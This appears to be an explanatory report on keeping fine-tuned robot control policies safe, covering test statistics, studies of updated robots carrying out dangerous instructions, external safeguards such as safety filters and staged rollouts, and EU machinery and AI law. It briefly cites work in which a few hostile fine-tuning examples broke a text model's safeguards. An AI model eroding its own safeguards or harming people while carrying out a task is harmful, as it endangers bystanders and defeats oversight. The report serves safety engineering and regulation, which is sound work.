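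Safe conduct also takes longer to test, because measured rates vary more by chance when they are closer to 50%. Detecting a fall from 78% to 73% takes about 1,160 attempts with each version. Recording the size of each violation helps, since with a limit of 200 newtons, a yes-or-no score is the same for a contact of 201 newtons as for one of 500. Fan and colleagues score the worst violation in each attempt from 0 at the limit to 1 at a severe level, usually twice the limit, so a contact of 300 newtons scores 0.5.

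Their simulated scenes contain no people, so these results don't measure how close the robot comes to anyone or how fast it moves nearby. Fan and colleagues based the 200-newton limit on a standard for contact between people and robots, but they use it as a stand-in and don't claim that it certifies a robot as safe. For the dishwashing room, the hotel would have to measure speed and distance on the physical robot, preferably with a dummy in place of a person.

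### Does fine-tuning weaken safe behaviour?

How fine-tuning affects safety depends on what the training rewards. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied a simulated mobile robot that had learned by imitation to find and pick up household objects. The paper compared this starting policy with one fine-tuned by reinforcement learning for task success alone, and with one fine-tuned under safety constraints. The table shows each policy's success rate and its average number of safety violations per attempt. Violations included colliding with furniture and knocking down a precariously placed object.

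| Policy | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Find and pick up: success | Find and pick up: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 43% | 13.5 | 86% | 10.3 | 14% | 14.0 |
| Tuned for success | 82% | 12.4 | 91% | 7.1 | 61% | 43.4 |
| Tuned with constraints | 87% | 1.9 | 93% | 0.4 | 64% | 8.1 |

Training for success alone does not always make a robot less safe. It tripled the safety cost on the combined task but slightly lowered it on the other two. When Zhang and colleagues made the tasks practically impossible, the safety cost was 14.6 for the starting policy, 71.7 after training for success alone, and 2.2 after constrained training. A robot that has learned to persist may keep colliding with things when it should give up.

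The constrained version solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \Big[-J_r(\theta) + \sum_i \lambda_i J_{c_i}(\theta)\Big],$$

where $J_r$ is the expected reward and $J_{c_i}$ the expected cost of violation type $i$. In practice, the weight $\lambda_i$ rises while that cost is above its limit and falls when it is below. The policy learns to avoid only the dangers it meets in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in simple single rooms without the hazardous arrangements, its cost on the finding task was 5.0 instead of 1.9.

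The constraint also applies to an average, so some violations remain. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains a policy to pursue the task only where it can still stay safe, and to concentrate on recovery near unsafe states. Its safety costs were on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's. Safe behaviour is learned in both cases, and these comparisons do not test whether it would survive a later round of ordinary fine-tuning.

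### Dangerous instructions

Some instructions are dangerous no matter how gently the robot moves. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that require nearly the same movement, but only one task in each pair is safe. For example, the robot might put a power bank on a tray or on a stove. They fine-tuned four VLAs on only the safe tasks. As the policies improved at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones, which were not included in training.

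The same thing happened on a physical arm, with 100 attempts per instruction and a soft mannequin in place of a child. After fine-tuning on safe tasks, Pi0 succeeded in 46.0% of attempts at those tasks and carried out the matched dangerous instructions in 39.6% of attempts. Mixing in an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot approaches and then withdraws cut the rate for dangerous instructions to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks was 47.4%.

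The early checkpoints did little harm mainly because they could do very little. The policy then gained a skill without learning when not to use it, so this result isn't evidence that fine-tuning erased an earlier tendency to refuse. Either way, a robot that seemed harmless before an update can become dangerous after it.

A robot can fail at a dangerous task without having refused it. In simulation, Pi0 completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but reached the point just before completion in 61%. An acceptance test should therefore record how far the robot went, and pair each dangerous instruction with a safe one to confirm that the robot was capable of the dangerous task. After the refusal training, the physical robot did not hand the mannequin a dangerous object in any of 100 attempts, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

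Refusals may be easy to lose in later updates. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) warns that heavy fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks can make a policy less sensitive to its instruction, so that it responds mostly to visual input. Such a policy could not tell a forbidden request from a permitted one in the same scene. The report's remedy is to mix some pretraining data into the fine-tuning. Chen, Gao and colleagues taught refusal in the same round as the safe tasks, so their results do not show whether the refusals would last through a further update.

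Direct evidence that harmless-looking training data can undo a refusal comes from text-generating models. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) cites work in which ten hostile examples broke a model's safeguards, and other work in which ordinary data weakened them. Those models had undergone extensive safety training, which most robot policies have not, so the effect may differ in size for robots.

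### Learning in sequence under safety constraints

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested forgetting and safety together in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. In one simulation, a two-legged "cheetah" had to run without exceeding a speed limit while losing and regaining a leg every million time steps. In another, an arm was given a new task every 2 million steps and had to avoid tipping over a nearby coffee mug. Each robot later returned to earlier conditions.

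The table compares four methods. PPO ignores safety, while constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits the expected safety violations at each update. PPO with EWC adds EWC's weight protection, and Safe EWC also subtracts violations from the reward. Forgetting is the share of the performance gained in an earlier condition that the robot has lost when it returns to that condition.

| Method | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
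|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| PPO with EWC | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

No method did well on every measure. Safe EWC hardly ever finished a task on the arm, which undercuts its otherwise good results there. EWC by itself preserved any behaviour the reward had taught, including speeding. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) had already found that EWC forgot less than CPO but violated the constraints heavily.

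Coursey and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between keeping skills and respecting constraints. Their evidence comes largely from CPO, because two other safety methods led to about as much forgetting as plain PPO on the cheetah. Safety costs on the arm also varied widely between runs and tasks, and for PPO the standard deviation was more than twice the mean.

For an owner, the most important finding is that CPO's violations jumped when the task changed, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same. This happened when the arm switched from turning a tap to pressing a button, and again when it later returned to the button. The first attempts after a change of task therefore need the closest supervision. The experiments used small networks trained from scratch, signalled each change of task to them, and limited violations only on average. A large VLA might behave differently,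 but an average limit would still be too weak for a robot near people.

### Safeguards outside the policy

A separate system can enforce some limits whatever the policy has forgotten. Speed and distance monitoring uses its own sensors to slow or stop the robot when a person comes close. The distance it must keep is roughly

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b,$$

where $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $t_r$ is the system's reaction time, $t_s$ the time the robot takes to stop, and $b$ its braking distance. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 0.5, and the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops the arm in another 0.3, the distance is about 0.77 metres, plus a margin for sensor error. The monitor cannot tell a cup from a knife, and it won't prevent a bad grip that sends a glass to the floor. It also fails if a person stands where its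 sensors cannot see, or if a heavier gripper lengthens the braking distance and nobody updates the settings.

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and replaces a dangerous movement with the nearest permitted one. *VLSA* (2025) argues for this design because safety training usually makes safety one goal among others instead of a hard limit. Its filter uses a control barrier function, a measure $h$ of the remaining safety margin, and allows only movements for which

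$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h.$$

With $\gamma = 2$ per second, the gripper may approach an obstacle at up to 40 cm per second when the margin is 20 cm, and up to 10 cm per second when it is 5 cm. *VLSA* reports that the filter improved obstacle avoidance by more than 50%. However, a filter protects only against obstacles that its perception system has located and dangers that someone has written as constraints. A robot could smoothly pour bleach into a saucepan without violating any constraint. A filter can also hide a policy's deterioration by correcting it increasingly often, so an owner should compare the number of corrections before and after each update.

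A general vision-language model can check the instruction and the scene before the robot acts. In Chen, Gao and colleagues' tests, a model used this way caught every electrical and fire hazard and 93% of dangers to people, but none of the cases in which the robot would damage or throw away someone's property. It also stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. Fine-tuning the robot policy does not change the checking model, so it misses the same kinds of hazard from one policy version to the next.

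The owner can also run the new version alongside the old one without letting it control the robot. Both versions receive the same camera images, but software only records the movements the new version proposes. This puts nobody at risk and quickly reveals invalid commands, slow responses and large changes in behaviour. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study on a physical arm, found that OpenVLA's outputs changed markedly after fine-tuning, even on recorded inputs previously used to validate it. A changed output may still be good, though. More importantly, the trial cannot show how the new version would cope with its own mistakes, because the old version's movements determine what the cameras see.

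A staged release gradually hands control to the updated policy. A manufacturer could start with a few supervised robots, and a hotel with only one robot could start with plastic cups, at low speed, during quiet hours. This limits the damage from common failures but will probably miss rare ones. If a dangerous movement occurs once in 1,000 attempts, a first stage of 200 attempts has only an 18% chance of revealing it. The early stages also can't reveal damage to skills the robot doesn't use in them.

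If an updated policy goes wrong, the owner can return to the last checkpoint. This restores the old weights exactly, but restores the old behaviour only if the camera, the gripper and the software that scales the movements still match the setup those weights were trained for. The owner has to store those settings with the weights, and keep several older checkpoints in case the fault began before the last update. Going back also removes the newest skill, and because it happens only after somebody has noticed the problem, the robot may already have caused damage.

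## Standards and laws for robots that change after sale

The European Union requires manufacturers to show that a machine is safe before selling it. From 20 January 2027, its rules will explicitly cover machines whose behaviour changes after sale. They do not require an updated robot to keep its old skills, but forgetting matters legally when it creates a danger, for example when a robot that can no longer grip as well starts dropping boxes on people's feet.

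### What a maker has to show

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It requires the maker to assess the risks, compile technical documentation and declare that the machine meets the safety requirements. For most machines, including ordinary factory arms, no outsider has to check this work. An independent examiner, called a notified body, must check a short list of products, which includes safety components and built-in systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". A safety function reduces a risk, for example by slowing an arm when a person comes near, so the term does not cover ordinary tasks such as packing a carton.

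Several requirements matter for a robot that keeps learning:

- The risk assessment must cover hazards from changes in behaviour that the maker intends and can foresee at the time of sale. The regulation's preamble adds foreseen software updates.
- A self-evolving robot must stay within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at any time.
- Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning.
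- The robot must record changes to its software. Logs of safety software versions must cover five years, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems one year.

None of these requirements specifies how many attempts a test needs or how much skill a robot may lose. The term "defined task" is also hard to apply to a vision-language-action model, which accepts any written instruction. Its maker would have to choose a limited set of tasks and probably enforce the limits outside the policy.

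The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a company that sells certification services, reads the term as covering most machine-learning components, even those whose weights stay fixed after training. A narrower reading covers only machines that change themselves during use. This might exclude a policy that a technician retrains twice a year, because its weights stay fixed between updates. The narrower reading fits the regulation's references to an "intended evolution" during a machine's life, but a maker can't safely rely on that reading.

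Official guidance has not settled the question. According to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by the compliance-software company IBF Solutions, on 5 November 2026 an expert group approved four chapters of the European Commission's guide. The text on AI safety functions still needed agreement, and even the finished guide will not be legally binding.

### When an update counts as a new product

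A "substantial modification" after sale requires a new assessment of the machine. Under the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change is substantial if it meets three conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

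A business that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, including the declaration that the machine is safe. The threshold is lower for importers and dealers, who take on these duties when they modify a machine in a way that might affect its compliance.

The third condition fits learned policies badly. If an unplanned update makes an arm swing closer to people, the best remedy may be more training. Retraining is not a guard, a protective device or a structural measure, so on a literal reading the update does not count as substantial. The preamble refers more broadly to "new significant protective measures", which might include retraining. Employers have a separate duty to give workers safe equipment.

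The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines "substantial modification" differently for the systems it classes as high-risk. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

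That rule no longer applies directly to machinery, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements in July 2026. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety standards, writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change was presented at short notice and was contentious for a long time. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, notes that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

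The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale. The 2026 amendment does not list the article on changes fixed in advance, but it does list the AI Act's documentation rules, which also require a description of such changes. For now, the phrase "foreseen or planned by the manufacturer" in the Machinery Regulation serves a similar purpose.

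When a company takes over as provider of an AI system, the AI Act requires the original provider to give it documentation, information about known failures and technical access. The amendment does not require the Commission to extend this duty to machinery. A factory that takes on the manufacturer's duties might therefore have to vouch for a policy without knowing how its developer trained or tested it.

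The amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone the Machinery Regulation, so for up to a year and a half, makers of learned safety functions may need a notified body before the detailed AI requirements for machinery exist. Until then, they can use standards written for the AI Act, once the Commission has recognised them.

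### The robot standard

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition has two parts, one for the robot itself and one for the complete installation, including the gripper, the objects it handles and the surroundings. The standard sets requirements for safety functions such as stopping the arm, limiting its speed and force, and monitoring its distance from people.

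A robot arm that is harmless holding a sponge can be dangerous holding a knife, so a new task can call for a new risk assessment even if nobody has altered the robot. But the standard does not include a test of whether a retrained policy has kept its old skills. It relies mainly on safeguards that work regardless of which program controls the arm.

The standard is voluntary. In the EU, following a standard creates a legal presumption of safety only for the requirements it covers, and only once the Commission has listed it. Draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, show that the first such list under the new regulation was still pending in April.

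### A factory arm learns to pack jars

Suppose a robot arm packs boxes of soap beside a worker, and a separate certified system limits the arm's speed and force. The factory then fine-tunes the policy so that the arm can also pack 1 kg glass jars.

The factory has to reassess the installation because a jar can break or fall on someone's foot, and a heavier load may lengthen the stopping distance and increase the force of a collision. It should also retest the soap task, because the update may have weakened the arm's grip on the boxes. The Machinery Regulation calls for particular attention to objects that a machine could drop or throw. Limiting speed and force does not prevent a bad grip. The certified system does not need a new certificate if its hardware, software and settings are unchanged and the jars are within its load limit.

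Whether the update is a substantial modification depends on what the manufacturer planned and what protection the jars require.

| Manufacturer's plan | Protection needed for the jars | Legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Customers may add packing tasks with loads up to 2 kg, including glass | Existing safeguards are enough | Not substantial; the factory follows the manufacturer's instructions |
| No plan for new tasks | Existing safeguards are enough | Not substantial; the factory should keep a risk assessment that shows why |
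| No plan for new tasks | A light curtain that requires changes to the safety control system | Substantial; the factory takes on the manufacturer's duties |

A manufacturer that planned for "any packing task", so that no update would count as substantial, would have to assess the risks of every packing task, including packing kitchen knives.

The packing policy could still be a "safety component" under the AI Act. The 2026 amendment excludes systems used only for purposes such as automation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger people. A policy that can drop a jar on someone may meet that condition. But the Act classes a safety component as high-risk only if the product it belongs to also needs an outside assessment, which an ordinary factory arm does not.

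### When the policy is the safeguard

A policy performs a safety function if it slows the arm when a hand appears in the camera image and the factory relies on this to run the arm faster. If the policy also counts as self-evolving, a notified body has to assess it, as the Machinery Expert Group confirms for this part of the list. Conventional devices that detect people are on a less strict part of the list, so their makers can certify them without outside help if they fully apply suitable recognised standards.

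Fine-tuning a packing arm to handle jars changes weights that its policy also uses to recognise hands, so the arm may no longer slow down for a worker in blue gloves. Every packing update therefore requires a new check of hand detection, with old and new objects and in varied lighting. The maker can avoid much of this work by detecting hands with a separate network whose weights stay fixed. Even then, reflections from the jars could cause detection errors, so a new task still needs some testing.

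### Approving a process or each version

The Machinery Regulation allows three procedures for approving learned safety functions. In a type examination, the notified body examines the design and a sample machine, then issues a certificate valid for at most five years. The manufacturer must report every modification that may affect safety compliance, and each one needs additional approval. Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves the manufacturer's system for design, production and testing. It then audits the system regularly and may make surprise visits. The manufacturer must report changes to the system, but the procedure doesn't require separate approval of each new software version. Under unit verification, the notified body tests an individual machine.

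US medical-device law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve future updates within stated limits. The FDA can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. An update that follows the plan needs no new application. A change outside the plan may need one, and the plan cannot give the device a new intended use.

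A similar plan for the factory arm might allow new packing tasks with loads up to 2 kg and the same gripper and cameras. It could require replay of recordings from every old task, set the largest acceptable drop in performance on each, and state when the factory must restore the previous version. The FDA does not regulate factory robots. The comparison is also limited because a robot that learns a new task gains new ways to cause harm, while retraining a program that detects tumours usually leaves its task unchanged, so the maker can compare versions on the same images.

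One argument for approving the process is that a maker may delay fixing a dangerous fault if every update has to wait for an outside examiner. Van der Zwaan (2026), an executive at the software-tools company Solid Sands, argues that certifying a product once and then freezing its software no longer suits machines that need security patches and other updates. The argument concerns conventional software, and the company has a commercial interest in continuous checking, but the point about patches applies to robots too. Process approval can also cover things that an examination of one version may miss, such as how the maker stores old recordings and responds to accidents.

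The main objection is that a sound process can produce a bad policy. Hong and colleagues found that the same replay method can work well with one task order and badly with another. An examiner who approved the method after seeing only the good result would have had no warning of the bad one. The manufacturer also has a commercial reason to release an update, so its judgement of the test results deserves less trust than an outsider's.

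Testing every version from scratch is not realistic for a safety function. A common target for robot safety functions is fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 125 days for 1,000 robots running day and night, and each update would require another 125 days. For conventional safety systems, engineers can calculate much of the failure rate from the reliability of the parts, but there is no comparable calculation for millions of learned weights.

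Approving the update process seems sufficient for a packing policy behind independent safeguards, if the process includes testing every version on every old task and rejecting those that fail. A learned safety function needs an outside assessment of each new version, because there may be nothing else to stop the arm if an update damages the function. A manufacturer that finds this too slow can freeze the safety function and update only the packing policy.
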